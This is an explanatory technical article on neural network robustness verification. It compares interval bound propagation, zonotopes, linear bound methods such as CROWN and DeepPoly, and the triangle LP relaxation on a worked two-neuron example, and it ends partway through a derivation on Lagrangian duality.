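# Neural network robustness verification algorithms: how they are related and how to compare them

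## What does a robustness verifier have to prove?

Neural network robustness verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives the same answer for every input close to a given one. For example, if an image classifier in a car reads a picture of a traffic sign correctly, an algorithm called a verifier tries to prove that no slight change to the pixels would make the classifier read a different sign. Testing cannot prove this because, as Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the set of possible inputs is effectively infinite. A verifier therefore has to reason about a whole region of inputs at once. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, credit Zakrzewski with the first method, which handled networks with one hidden layer. Verifying larger networks became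 possible only shortly before that paper, when researchers began to exploit the structure of ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network.

### Networks, small changes and margins

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of biases b, and applies an activation function to every entry. Each entry, together with its activation, is a neuron. In a ReLU network the activation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and turns a negative one into 0. The last layer usually has no activation. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with three neurons, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The last two terms add up to x2, and the first adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger, so this network computes the larger of its two inputs. Every ReLU network is piecewise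 linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. A classifier's last layer outputs one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from one the network classifies correctly but receives a different class. Making "slightly" precise requires a measure of distance and a radius ε. The ℓ∞ ball around an input x0 is a box containing every input in which no coordinate has moved by more than ε. The ℓ2 ball contains every input within Euclidean distance ε of x0. Robustness over these two balls means very different things at the same ε, because a corner of the ℓ∞ ball lies at Euclidean distance ε√n from x0, where n is the number of coordinates. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, that distance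 is 28ε. Verification papers favour the ℓ∞ ball, and sometimes the ℓ1 ball, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, because linear inequalities describe both, as Liu and colleagues note. Neither ball is a good model of what looks the same to a person, since a small rotation of an image can change many pixels by a large amount.

Now let s(x) be the score of the correct class at input x, and r(x) the highest score among its rivals. The margin is m(x) = s(x) − r(x), and the network is robust on a ball B around x0 exactly when

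minimum of m(x) over all x in B > 0.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) states the problem in this form, except that s is the score of the class the network predicts at x0, while Bunel and colleagues use the score of the true label. A proof also establishes that the network classifies x0 correctly only if it uses the true label. Under either convention, the proof covers only one ball around one input.

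Many other properties reduce to the same question. To check a linear inequality c·y ≥ b on the output vector y, Bunel and colleagues add a layer with a single output, c·y − b, and ask whether that output can go below zero. Robustness against one rival class is the special case where c has weight 1 on the correct class's score and −1 on the rival's, and b = 0. For several inequalities, the network outputs the smallest of the corresponding quantities if all must hold, or the largest if one is enough. A ReLU can compute the maximum, because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. Any combination of linear inequalities by "and" and "or" therefore reduces to one number whose minimum has to be positive. The conversion doesn't make anything easier to prove, as Bunel and colleagues say, but it lets one procedure handle a property that earlier tools had to break into separate queries.

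Bollig lists properties that compare two computations. One version of fairness requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. Equivalence requires that a small network agree with a large one on a given set of inputs, so that the small one can safely replace it. Both properties fit the form once the two computations are placed side by side in one larger network. Properties that unfold over time need a more expressive language. An example is that a controller must bring a variable back below a threshold soon after the variable crosses it.

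### A network small enough to solve by hand

Verifiers differ mainly in how far their bounds fall short of the truth, and a case with a known answer makes the shortfall visible. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere in [−1, 1]; this is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 around the origin. Two neurons receive

z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,

and the output is S = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). The property to prove is that S stays below 2.6. In the standard form the margin is 2.6 − S, which a last layer with weights −1 and −1 and bias 2.6 computes.

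Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so there are four cases.

| Signs of the neurons' inputs | S equals | Smallest S | Largest S |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | z1 + z2 = 2·x1 | 0 | 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | z1 = x1 + x2 | 0 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≥ 0 | z2 = x1 − x2 | 0 | 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

S therefore stays within [0, 2]. It takes every value in that range, because with x2 = 0, S rises steadily from 0 to 2 as x1 moves from 0 to 1. S equals its maximum along the whole edge x1 = 1, where S = (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2. The smallest margin is 2.6 − 2 = 0.6, so the property holds.

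The two neurons' inputs are not independent. z1 ranges from −2 at (−1, −1) to 2 at (1, 1), and z2 ranges from −2 at (−1, 1) to 2 at (1, −1). But z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 must also lie in [−2, 2], so the possible pairs (z1, z2) fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2), which has half the area of the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. The pair (2, 2), for instance, would need x1 = 2, which is outside its range of [−1, 1].

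### Bounds from above and from below

A real network has too many cases to tabulate, so we have to bound the minimum margin from above and below. An upper bound is easy to compute by evaluating the network at any point in the ball, because the margin there is at least as large as the minimum. An attack searches for a point where this bound is low. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Salman and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues, starts at a point in the ball and repeatedly uses the gradient of the margin to step in a direction that lowers it. If a step leaves the ball, PGD moves back to the nearest point in it. If PGD reaches a point where the margin is negative, that point is a counterexample and the property is false.

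If the attack finds no such point, that does not prove that none exists. In the two-neuron example, suppose PGD starts at (0.5, 0.2). Both neurons are on, S = 2·x1, and PGD follows the gradient by increasing x1 up to the edge, where the margin is 0.6, the true minimum. If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.1) instead, both neurons receive negative inputs and output 0. Small changes leave S at 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays put, with a margin of 2.6. The same happens from starting points in a quarter of the square. Both 0.6 and 2.6 are correct upper bounds on the minimum, but the attack alone gives no way to tell which is tight. Random restarts help in practice but do not provide a proof either.

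A proof of robustness needs a lower bound on the margin, which a relaxation can provide. The relaxation replaces the set of values the network can take with a larger set over which the margin is easier to minimise. Because the larger set contains every value the network can take, the minimum over it is at most the true minimum. If this relaxed minimum is positive, no counterexample exists. Only the sign of the bound matters, so it need not be exact. For the two-neuron network, the true minimum margin is 0.6, but a proof that S ≤ 2.5 is enough because it guarantees a margin of at least 0.1. A proof that S ≤ 3 gives a lower bound of −0.4, which is inconclusive, since the relaxed solution where S reaches 3 does not correspond to any input.

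When the lower bound is not positive and the attack has found no counterexample, the property is neither proved nor disproved. The bound may be too loose, or the attack may have missed a counterexample. The verifier can return "unknown" or continue, typically by branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts with tighter bounds.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question with a proof or a counterexample. Liu and colleagues split this second requirement into completeness, which rules out both "unknown" answers and false alarms, and termination, which guarantees that the algorithm stops after finitely many steps. All the methods in their survey are sound, but not all are complete. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. The tightness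 of the lower bound distinguishes good incomplete verifiers from poor ones and largely determines how long complete verifiers run.

### Where the difficulty comes from

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The convex hull of a set is the smallest convex set that contains it; the diamond above is the convex hull of its four corners. A linear program is the problem of minimising a linear function over the points that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. Those points always form a convex set. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

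Without ReLUs, verification over an ℓ∞ ball would be a linear program. ReLUs prevent this because their graph has a bend and is therefore not convex. For example, the points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) lie on the graph, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. Many verifiers therefore replace the graph with its convex hull, a step called the triangle relaxation.

The bend's effect on verification depends on which values can reach the neuron. Pre-activation bounds are proven lower and upper limits, l and u, on the input to the activation function. If l ≥ 0, the verifier can treat the ReLU as the identity. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0. The bend matters only when l < 0 < u, and the neuron is then called unstable. Both neurons in the example are unstable, with l = −2 and u = 2. Loose bounds make more neurons count as unstable than really are, so verifiers spend much of their effort computing tight bounds.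 Salman and colleagues describe the common method, which is to solve a smaller version of the verification problem for each neuron, layer by layer. A practical network may require solving millions of these smaller problems.

Once each unstable neuron is fixed as on or off, the problem is again a linear program. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2^k combinations of states; the table's four rows show the case k = 2. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the fact that fixed states leave a linear program to show that the search for a counterexample is in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The solution here is the list of neuron states, and one linear program checks it. The same argument gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks whose number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

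Exact verification is NP-hard in general, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues published this result in 2017. Sälzer and Lange later repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Because robustness asserts that no counterexample exists, verifying it belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose complements are in NP. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the ℓ∞ version is coNP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in that class. Changing the shape of the input set does not help much. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves coNP-hardness for any fixed input set with a non-empty interior, again with one hidden layer and one output.

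*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows how a small network can encode MaxCut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. The network has an input xi in [0, 1] for each vertex i. Its output is a sum with one term for each edge between i and j, ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi), which equals the distance between xi and xj. The sum is convex in each input, so moving an input to at least one of its endpoints doesn't lower the sum, and some maximum therefore has every input at 0 or 1. Such an assignment divides the vertices into two groups, and the sum counts the edges between them. A verifier that could always decide whether the output stays below a given threshold could therefore solve MaxCut.

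Verification can remain hard even when a little noise is added to the weights. Soltanalian shows this with a different construction, which encodes a logical formula of m clauses so that the output's maximum lies at least m/60 above or below the threshold, depending on whether the formula has a solution. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1/2048 on every weight and bias also shifts the output by an amount that grows in proportion to m, but with probability at least 1 − e^(−m/8) the shift is smaller than that gap and the answer stays correct. No exact verifier can therefore run in expected polynomial time on the noisy version of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP efficiently. The theorem is about the worst network an adversary could pick before the noise is added, and the networks that people train may be easier.

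NP-hardness does not mean that exact verification must take exponential time, because whether P equals NP is still open. Some lower bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the logic problem 3-SAT. They lost that support in October 2026, when OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported in *Computational Complexity*. OpenAI had checked the proof by computer in the language Lean, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

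## How are bounds carried through a network layer by layer?

In the two-neuron example, the pre-activation bounds l = −2 and u = 2 follow directly from the ranges of x1 and x2. In a deeper network, the values entering the second layer depend on the ReLUs of the first, so a verifier has to compute bounds one layer at a time. It encloses the values that can leave the first layer in a simple shape, computes what the second layer can produce from that shape, encloses the result again, and continues to the output. The main choice is which shape to use. This layer-by-layer procedure is a form of abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on sets of values instead of single values. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) used it to certify neural networks.

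### Intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) uses a box, with one interval per neuron. Suppose each entry of a layer's input x lies between the matching entries of two vectors, lo and hi. Split the weight matrix W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. Then z = Wx + b lies between

W⁺·lo + W⁻·hi + b and W⁺·hi + W⁻·lo + b,

because z is smallest when the inputs with positive weights are at their lowest and those with negative weights are at their highest. ReLU is an increasing function, so it turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The same rule covers the sigmoid and any other increasing activation.

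In the two-neuron example, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU's output lies in [0, 2] and S lies in [0, 4]. The guaranteed margin is 2.6 − 4 = −1.4, which is negative and so doesn't prove robustness. S could reach 4 only if z1 and z2 were both 2, and that pair lies outside the diamond of possible values. Intervals can't exclude it because they don't record that the two neurons share their inputs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) gives the simplest case, in which x lies in [−1, 1] and interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0.

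IBP takes very little computation, only two forward passes through the network (*Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, 2019). Its bounds can be quite weak for networks in general, but *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that training can adapt a network until the bounds become tight. The training starts with the ordinary loss and a small radius, then gradually increases both the radius and the weight of a worst-case loss computed from the intervals. According to the 2019 paper, the result is sensitive to this schedule, and finding a good one for a new data set can take many experiments.

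### Zonotopes

A zonotope records some of the dependence that a box loses. It writes each coordinate as

x_i = c_i + g_i1·e1 + g_i2·e2 + …,

where every "noise symbol" e_j can take any value in [−1, 1] and all the coordinates share the same symbols. A box is the special case in which each coordinate has a symbol of its own. Multiplying by a weight matrix and adding a bias only changes the numbers c and g, so a zonotope passes through these steps with no loss at all. The range of a coordinate is c_i plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of its g's.

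An unstable ReLU does cause a loss. DeepZ, the system that Singh, Gehr and colleagues describe in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines of slope a = u/(u − l). The lower line is a·z, and the upper line lies above it by h = −u·l/(u − l). The output becomes

a·z + h/2 + (h/2)·e_new,

where the new symbol moves the output across the band between the lines. AI2 also used zonotopes, but with a looser treatment of ReLU, and DeepZ significantly outperformed it, according to Salman and colleagues.

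In the two-neuron example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so z1 = e1 + e2 and z2 = e1 − e2. With l = −2 and u = 2, the slope is 1/2 and the band has height 1. The two outputs are

(e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2 and (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2.

Adding the two ReLU outputs cancels e2 and gives S = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound improves from 4 to 3 because the zonotope records that x2 raises one neuron's input as it lowers the other's. The lower bound worsens from 0 to −1, although a sum of two ReLUs can't be negative.

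The same cancellation is a reason to compute the margin, the difference between outputs, inside the network. Lemesle and colleagues take two outputs, y0 = 3·e0 + 2·e1 − 2 and y1 = e0 + 2·e1, and ask whether y0 ≤ y1. Bounded separately, y0 lies in [−7, 3] and y1 in [−3, 3], and these ranges overlap too much to give an answer. The 2·e1 terms cancel in the difference y0 − y1 = 2·e0 − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds.

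### Linear bounds and backward substitution

A third approach, used by Fast-Lin and CROWN, bounds the output directly by linear functions of the network's input. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, and *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which is more general.

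Both start with two lines for each unstable neuron. The upper line is u·(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line is α·z, where the slope parameter α lies between 0 and 1. To bound an output from below, write it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations plus a constant, and then:

1. Replace each unstable ReLU with its lower line if its coefficient in the sum is positive, and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. Replace a ReLU that is always on with z and one that is always off with 0.
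2. Substitute z = Wx + b. This multiplies the row of coefficients by W and adds the contribution of b to the constant.
3. Repeat both steps for the layer before, using the new coefficients, until only the network's input is left.
4. Minimise the resulting linear function over the ball.

The upper bound uses the same steps, but with the two lines in step 1 swapped and a maximisation in step 4. The sign in step 1 is the sign of the accumulated coefficient, which combines all the later layers, so it can differ from the sign of any single weight leaving the neuron.

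Step 4 has an exact formula. If the linear function is a·x + β and the ball is the ℓp ball of radius ε around x0, the minimum is

a·x0 + β − ε·‖a‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. For an ℓ∞ ball, the dual norm of a is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because every coordinate can move by ε in its worst direction. For an ℓ2 ball, it is the Euclidean length of a. For an ℓ1 ball, it is the largest absolute value among the entries of a, because the worst change moves a single coordinate by the full ε.

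Here is the whole pass for the margin in the two-neuron example, 2.6 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). Both coefficients are −1, so both neurons get their upper line, z/2 + 1. The margin is therefore at least

2.6 − (z1/2 + 1) − (z2/2 + 1) = 0.6 − z1/2 − z2/2.

Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 leaves 0.6 − x1. The coefficients are −1 for x1 and 0 for x2, the centre is the origin and ε = 1, so the minimum is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. This matches the bound S ≤ 3 from the zonotope and is not enough for a proof either.

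The pass requires the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. In the first layer, these bounds are exact because z is a linear function of the input. Given these bounds, the same four steps bound each neuron in the second layer as if it were an output, then each neuron in the third, and so on.

The method also works for input sets other than boxes, because it uses the input ball only in the last step. If the input set is the ℓ2 ball of radius 1, a disc inside the original square, then z1 and z2 range over [−√2, √2] and each upper line is z/2 + √2/2. Adding the two lines gives S ≤ x1 + √2 ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which proves the property on the disc. An ellipsoid could match the disc exactly, but a zonotope has flat sides, so a verifier that uses zonotopes has to enclose the disc in one first. If it uses the square, the bound is 3 again.

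### Different algorithms, same bounds

Fast-Lin always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper line, u/(u − l). DeepZ uses the same two lines. When the input region is a box, the two methods return identical bounds, even though DeepZ works forwards with noise symbols and Fast-Lin works backwards with coefficients.

Suppose a neuron's output has coefficient c in the quantity to be bounded from above. In the zonotope, the constant h/2 and the new symbol together add at most c·h/2 + |c|·h/2, which is c·h when c is positive and 0 when c is negative. Backward substitution adds the same amounts, because it uses the upper line when c is positive and the lower line when c is negative. The coefficient passed on to z is c·u/(u − l) for either sign of c, so when the two lines have equal slopes, a forward pass can fix the slope before the sign is known. When the slopes differ, the coefficient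 passed on depends on the sign of c, which is already known when backward substitution reaches the neuron.

Neurify, a 2018 verifier by Wang and colleagues, uses the same pair of lines, and Salman and colleagues report that it too gives the same numerical results as Fast-Lin. Neurify adds a branch-and-bound search. Weng and colleagues noticed that Fast-Lin's procedure for layer bounds also matches one that Wong and Kolter derived from the dual of a linear program.

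CROWN drops the requirement of equal slopes and lets α take any value from 0 to 1, separately for each neuron. Fast-Lin is the special case α = u/(u − l). *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) presents DeepPoly, which came from program analysis and describes its sets as polyhedra combined with intervals. DeepPoly uses different notation from CROWN but has the same relaxation and precision.

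IBP also fits this scheme. Salman and colleagues obtain it by stopping the backward substitution after one layer and using the intervals already computed there. The match is exact if the lower line has slope 0, because over [l, u] the lower line is then always 0 and the upper line has a maximum of u, which gives IBP's interval for the ReLU, [0, u]. Stopping after two or three layers would give methods between IBP and the full backward pass.

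The methods that share a relaxation differ in which activations and layers they handle. Fast-Lin and Neurify handle only ReLU. DeepZ also covers tanh and the sigmoid, and DeepPoly adds max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of several inputs. CROWN works with any activation that can be bounded above and below by linear functions. The sigmoid curves upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones, so the choice of lines depends on the input interval. If the inputs are all positive, the upper line is a tangent and the lower line joins the two ends of the curve. If they are all negative, the lower line is a tangent and the upper line joins the ends. If the interval contains 0, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and is tangent to it at a point on the right, which CROWN finds by binary search. CROWN also allows quadratic bounds, but these make step 4 a harder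 optimisation problem.

The methods also differ in how they handle rounding errors. Floating-point arithmetic can make a bound that is correct on paper slightly wrong when computed. DeepZ and DeepPoly allow for these errors in their calculations.

### The choice of lower slope

In the two-neuron example, the lower bound on S depends on whether the lower lines have slope 0 or 1. With slope 0, each ReLU is at least 0, so S ≥ 0. With slope 1, each ReLU is at least its input, so S ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≥ −2. The upper bound is 3 either way, because the ReLUs have only positive coefficients in S and its upper bound therefore uses only the upper lines.

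The second column below gives bounds on S − 2·x1. A network can compute this quantity with a skip connection, which carries an input past a layer.

| Method | Bounds on S | Lower bound on S − 2·x1 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] | −2 |
| Equal slopes (Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify) | [−1, 3] | −1 |
| Lower slope 0 | [0, 3] | −2 |
| Lower slope 1 | [−2, 3] | 0 |
| True values | [0, 2] | 0 |

Neither IBP nor zonotopes are always tighter, since each gives the better bound on one side of S. Intersecting their results gives [0, 3]. No fixed slope is always best either, since slope 0 gives the exact lower bound on S and the worst one on S − 2·x1, while slope 1 does the reverse. However, with slope 0 throughout, linear bounds on a network with one hidden layer are never looser than IBP, because both lines stay within IBP's interval for each ReLU.

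Zhang and colleagues set the slope α to 1 if u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU's graph, which is α·l²/2 + (1 − α)·u²/2. In the two-neuron example, l² = u² = 4, so the area is 2 for every slope. Because u = |l|, the rule sets the slope to 1 and produces [−2, 3], the loosest of the three linear results. For a given slope, the area depends only on the neuron's own bounds, but the best slope also depends on how later layers combine the neuron's output with others.

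The rule still does well on average. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on two image classifiers, a four-layer network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and a seven-layer network trained on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They used binary search to find the largest radius each method could certify, because l and u change with ε. Averaged over 100 images, CROWN's radius was 19% to 21% larger on the first network and 26% larger on the second, but CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. Part of the extra time probably comes from the unequal slopes, which require CROWN to compute separate input coefficients for the upper and lower bounds, whereas Fast-Lin uses one set for both.

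A larger certified radius can still be far below the true one. Weng and colleagues compared Fast-Lin with the exact verifier Reluplex on a small MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster, but it certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, while the true value computed by Reluplex was 0.078.

Newer verifiers treat the slopes of the lower lines as variables and improve them by gradient steps. This would not prove the property in the two-neuron example, because the margin's lower bound uses only upper lines and stays at −0.4 whatever the lower slopes are. In deeper networks, the lower slopes can affect both the lower and upper bounds, because they influence l and u in the hidden layers, which determine the upper lines.

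### What the bounds cost

In a network with m layers of n neurons each, IBP multiplies a matrix by a vector about twice per layer, so the number of operations grows as m·n². A backward pass for one margin takes a similar number of operations because it carries only one row of coefficients.

Linear bounds take a lot of computation because of the hidden layers. Bounding all n neurons in layer k means carrying n rows of coefficients back through k layers, with about n³ operations per layer. Adding this up over all m layers gives the O(m²n³) that Zhang and colleagues state for CROWN, so doubling the depth quadruples the work. On a single processor core, CROWN could still certify a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute.

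Zonotopes have the same growth in the worst case. Every unstable neuron adds a noise symbol, so by layer k there may be about k·n symbols, and multiplying their coefficients by an n-by-n weight matrix takes about k·n³ operations. Lemesle and colleagues limit the number of symbols by merging some, which keeps the result sound but makes it less precise.

CROWN-IBP is a compromise that reduces computation by using IBP for the hidden layers and running a single backward pass from the output. Adding a layer, T = ReLU(S − 1), to the two-neuron example shows how much tightness this loses. The true maximum of T is 1. IBP alone puts S − 1 in [−1, 3] and gives T ≤ 3. CROWN-IBP uses the same interval, so the upper line for T is (3/4)·S, and substituting S ≤ x1 + 2 gives T ≤ 2.25. If a backward pass with lower slope 0 first tightens the interval to [−1, 2], the line becomes (2/3)·S and T ≤ 2. Tighter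 bounds on a hidden neuron lower its upper line, which also tightens the bounds on later layers.

### Current implementations

The most widely used implementation of CROWN with optimised slopes is auto_LiRPA, a Python library. It computes the bounds for α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, every year from 2021 to 2024. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ alternative.

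Luna avoids part of the quadratic cost by running IBP first. Only the neurons that IBP leaves unstable need tighter bounds, so Luna runs no backward passes for layers without unstable neurons. It also skips the first layer, where IBP is exact on a box. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, similarly combines interval analysis with back-substitution. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network*, GPUPoly is as precise as DeepPoly and significantly faster on most networks, except those trained on PGD attacks, where the running time is the same.

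LeCates and Wu compared Luna with auto_LiRPA on 11 of the 16 regular benchmark sets from VNN-COMP 2025, using optimised slopes and the same number of optimisation steps for both. On CPUs, with five minutes per case, Luna finished 1,974 of the 2,004 cases and auto_LiRPA 1,887. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and slightly looser on two. On one set of controller networks, its output intervals were about 10% narrower. Both tools implement the same method, so the differences come from details that the method leaves open, such as whether a hidden neuron's bounds may loosen during optimisation. Luna prevents this by keeping the best bounds found so far. On a GPU, both tools finished every case, and Luna was 1.5 to 3.8 times faster, depending on the set.

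Luna's test suite also checks that CROWN's bounds are at least as tight as IBP's on every test case. On the two-neuron network, CROWN with the slope rule of Zhang and colleagues gives S ≥ −2, while IBP gives S ≥ 0, so a program using that rule would fail this check unless it kept the tighter of the two bounds.

PyRAT, a verifier that the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, always computes intervals alongside any other shape the user selects, such as zonotopes or DeepPoly's polyhedra, and intersects the results after layers like ReLU. It can also round lower bounds down and upper bounds up at every operation, so that they hold for exact arithmetic, but only on a CPU. Luna computes in floating point without this protection.

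PyRAT also rewrites some networks before analysing them. For max pooling, an earlier tool wrote max(a, b) as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b). PyRAT uses ReLU(a − b) + b, which leaves two fewer ReLUs to relax. This matters because ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) equals b, but its relaxation is looser. If b lies in [−1, 1], the equal-slope lines give an upper bound of b + 1/2, which reaches 1.5, although b never exceeds 1. The bounds in this section therefore depend on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes.

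## Why do so many verifiers solve the same linear program?

In the two-neuron example, zonotopes and linear bounds both gave S ≤ 3, and changing the slopes of the lower lines did not change the bound. The two methods agree because 3 is the optimum of a linear program (LP) that both solve approximately. Many other verifiers solve the same LP, including some that start from a formulation with no relaxation.

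### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a neuron's input z lies in [l, u] with l < 0 < u, and call its output y. The graph of y = ReLU(z) runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). Any convex set that contains the graph must contain these three corners, and therefore the whole triangle between them. The two pieces of the graph are sides of that triangle, so the triangle is the graph's convex hull. Three inequalities describe it:

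y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l).

Linear bound propagation keeps the last inequality but replaces the other two with a single inequality, y ≥ α·z. With l = −2 and u = 2, the triangle has area 2, while the region between the two remaining bounds has area 4 for every α.

The LP has a variable for each network input, each neuron's input z and each neuron's output y. Its constraints are the range of each network input, the equations z = Wx + b that link each layer to the one before, and the three inequalities for each unstable neuron. A neuron that is always on gets y = z, and one that is always off gets y = 0. The LP minimises the margin. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, De Palma and colleagues, 2020) describes this relaxation as the tightest published until then whose size grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

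Ehlers proposed the relaxation in 2017 as a step in the exact verifier Planet, and many papers call it the Planet relaxation. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2017), Wong and Kolter used it on its own to train networks with guaranteed robustness.

Mixed-integer programming leads to the same LP, as De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) show in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*. It describes a ReLU exactly by adding a variable δ that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off:

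y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·δ and y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ).

Now let δ take any value between 0 and 1. The last two inequalities require δ ≥ y/u and 1 − δ ≥ (z − y)/l, so a suitable δ exists exactly when y/u + (z − y)/l ≤ 1. Rearranging this gives y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle.

In the two-neuron example, the upper sides of the triangles are the lines that the backward pass used, so S ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3 also holds in the LP. The LP reaches 3 at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where z1 = z2 = 1. The triangles allow y1 = y2 = 1.5 there, although the real neurons both output 1 and S is 2. The margin's lower bound is still −0.4, so the LP fails to prove that S stays below 2.6. The error comes from the triangles, which extend 0.5 above the graph at z = 1, and no constraint stops both outputs from reaching 1.5 at once. The impossible pair z1 = z2 = 2 does not cause the error, since the LP's equations already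 exclude it.

The LP can still be far tighter than interval bounds. Wong and Kolter tested a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons each and two outputs. For ε = 0.05, the true outputs stayed within [1.81, 1.85] and [−1.33, −1.29], and the LP relaxation followed this region closely. Propagating intervals layer by layer gave [−11.68, 13.47] and [−16.36, 11.48]. At larger ε, the relaxation became much looser because more neurons were unstable.

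### A backward pass as a quick solution

Salman and colleagues describe linear bound propagation as a greedy way to solve this LP. The backward pass chooses a line for each neuron based on the sign of its coefficient, without considering the constraints on the other neurons. The resulting bound can be looser than the LP's optimum but never tighter.

The quantity S − x1 shows the difference. The triangles' lower sides give S ≥ 0 and S ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1. Averaging these gives S ≥ x1, so the LP's minimum of S − x1 is 0, which is also the true minimum. If both lower lines have slope α, the backward pass gives

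S − x1 ≥ 2α·x1 − x1 ≥ −|2α − 1|.

CROWN's slope rule sets α to 1 here, which gives a bound of −1. Setting α to 0 gives the same bound. The backward pass matches the LP bound only when α = 1/2.

Verifier designers accept such losses because general-purpose LP solvers are slow. Salman and colleagues estimate that computing all the bounds for a network with 10,000 neurons requires solving roughly 10,000 LPs per image. At ten seconds per LP, ten images would take about 11 days on one machine.

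### Replacing constraints with penalties

Lagrangian duality can reach the LP's optimum without such a solver. It removes some constraints and adds a penalty to the objective for violating them. The penalty per unit of violation is called a multiplier.

In the two-neuron example, keep the equations for z1 and z2, the input ranges, and the ranges 0 ≤ y1 ≤ 2 and 0 ≤ y2 ≤ 2. Replace the upper sides of the triangles with penalties, using the same multiplier λ ≥ 0 for both. The objective becomes

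2.6 − y1 − y2 + λ·(y1 − z1/2 − 1) + λ·(y2 − z2/2 − 1).

At any point that satisfies the original constraints, both brackets are at most 0, so the new objective is at most the margin. Its minimum is therefore a valid lower bound on the margin for every λ ≥ 0. This is weak duality. The new objective simplifies to

2.6 − 2λ − (1 − λ)·(y1 + y2) − λ·x1,

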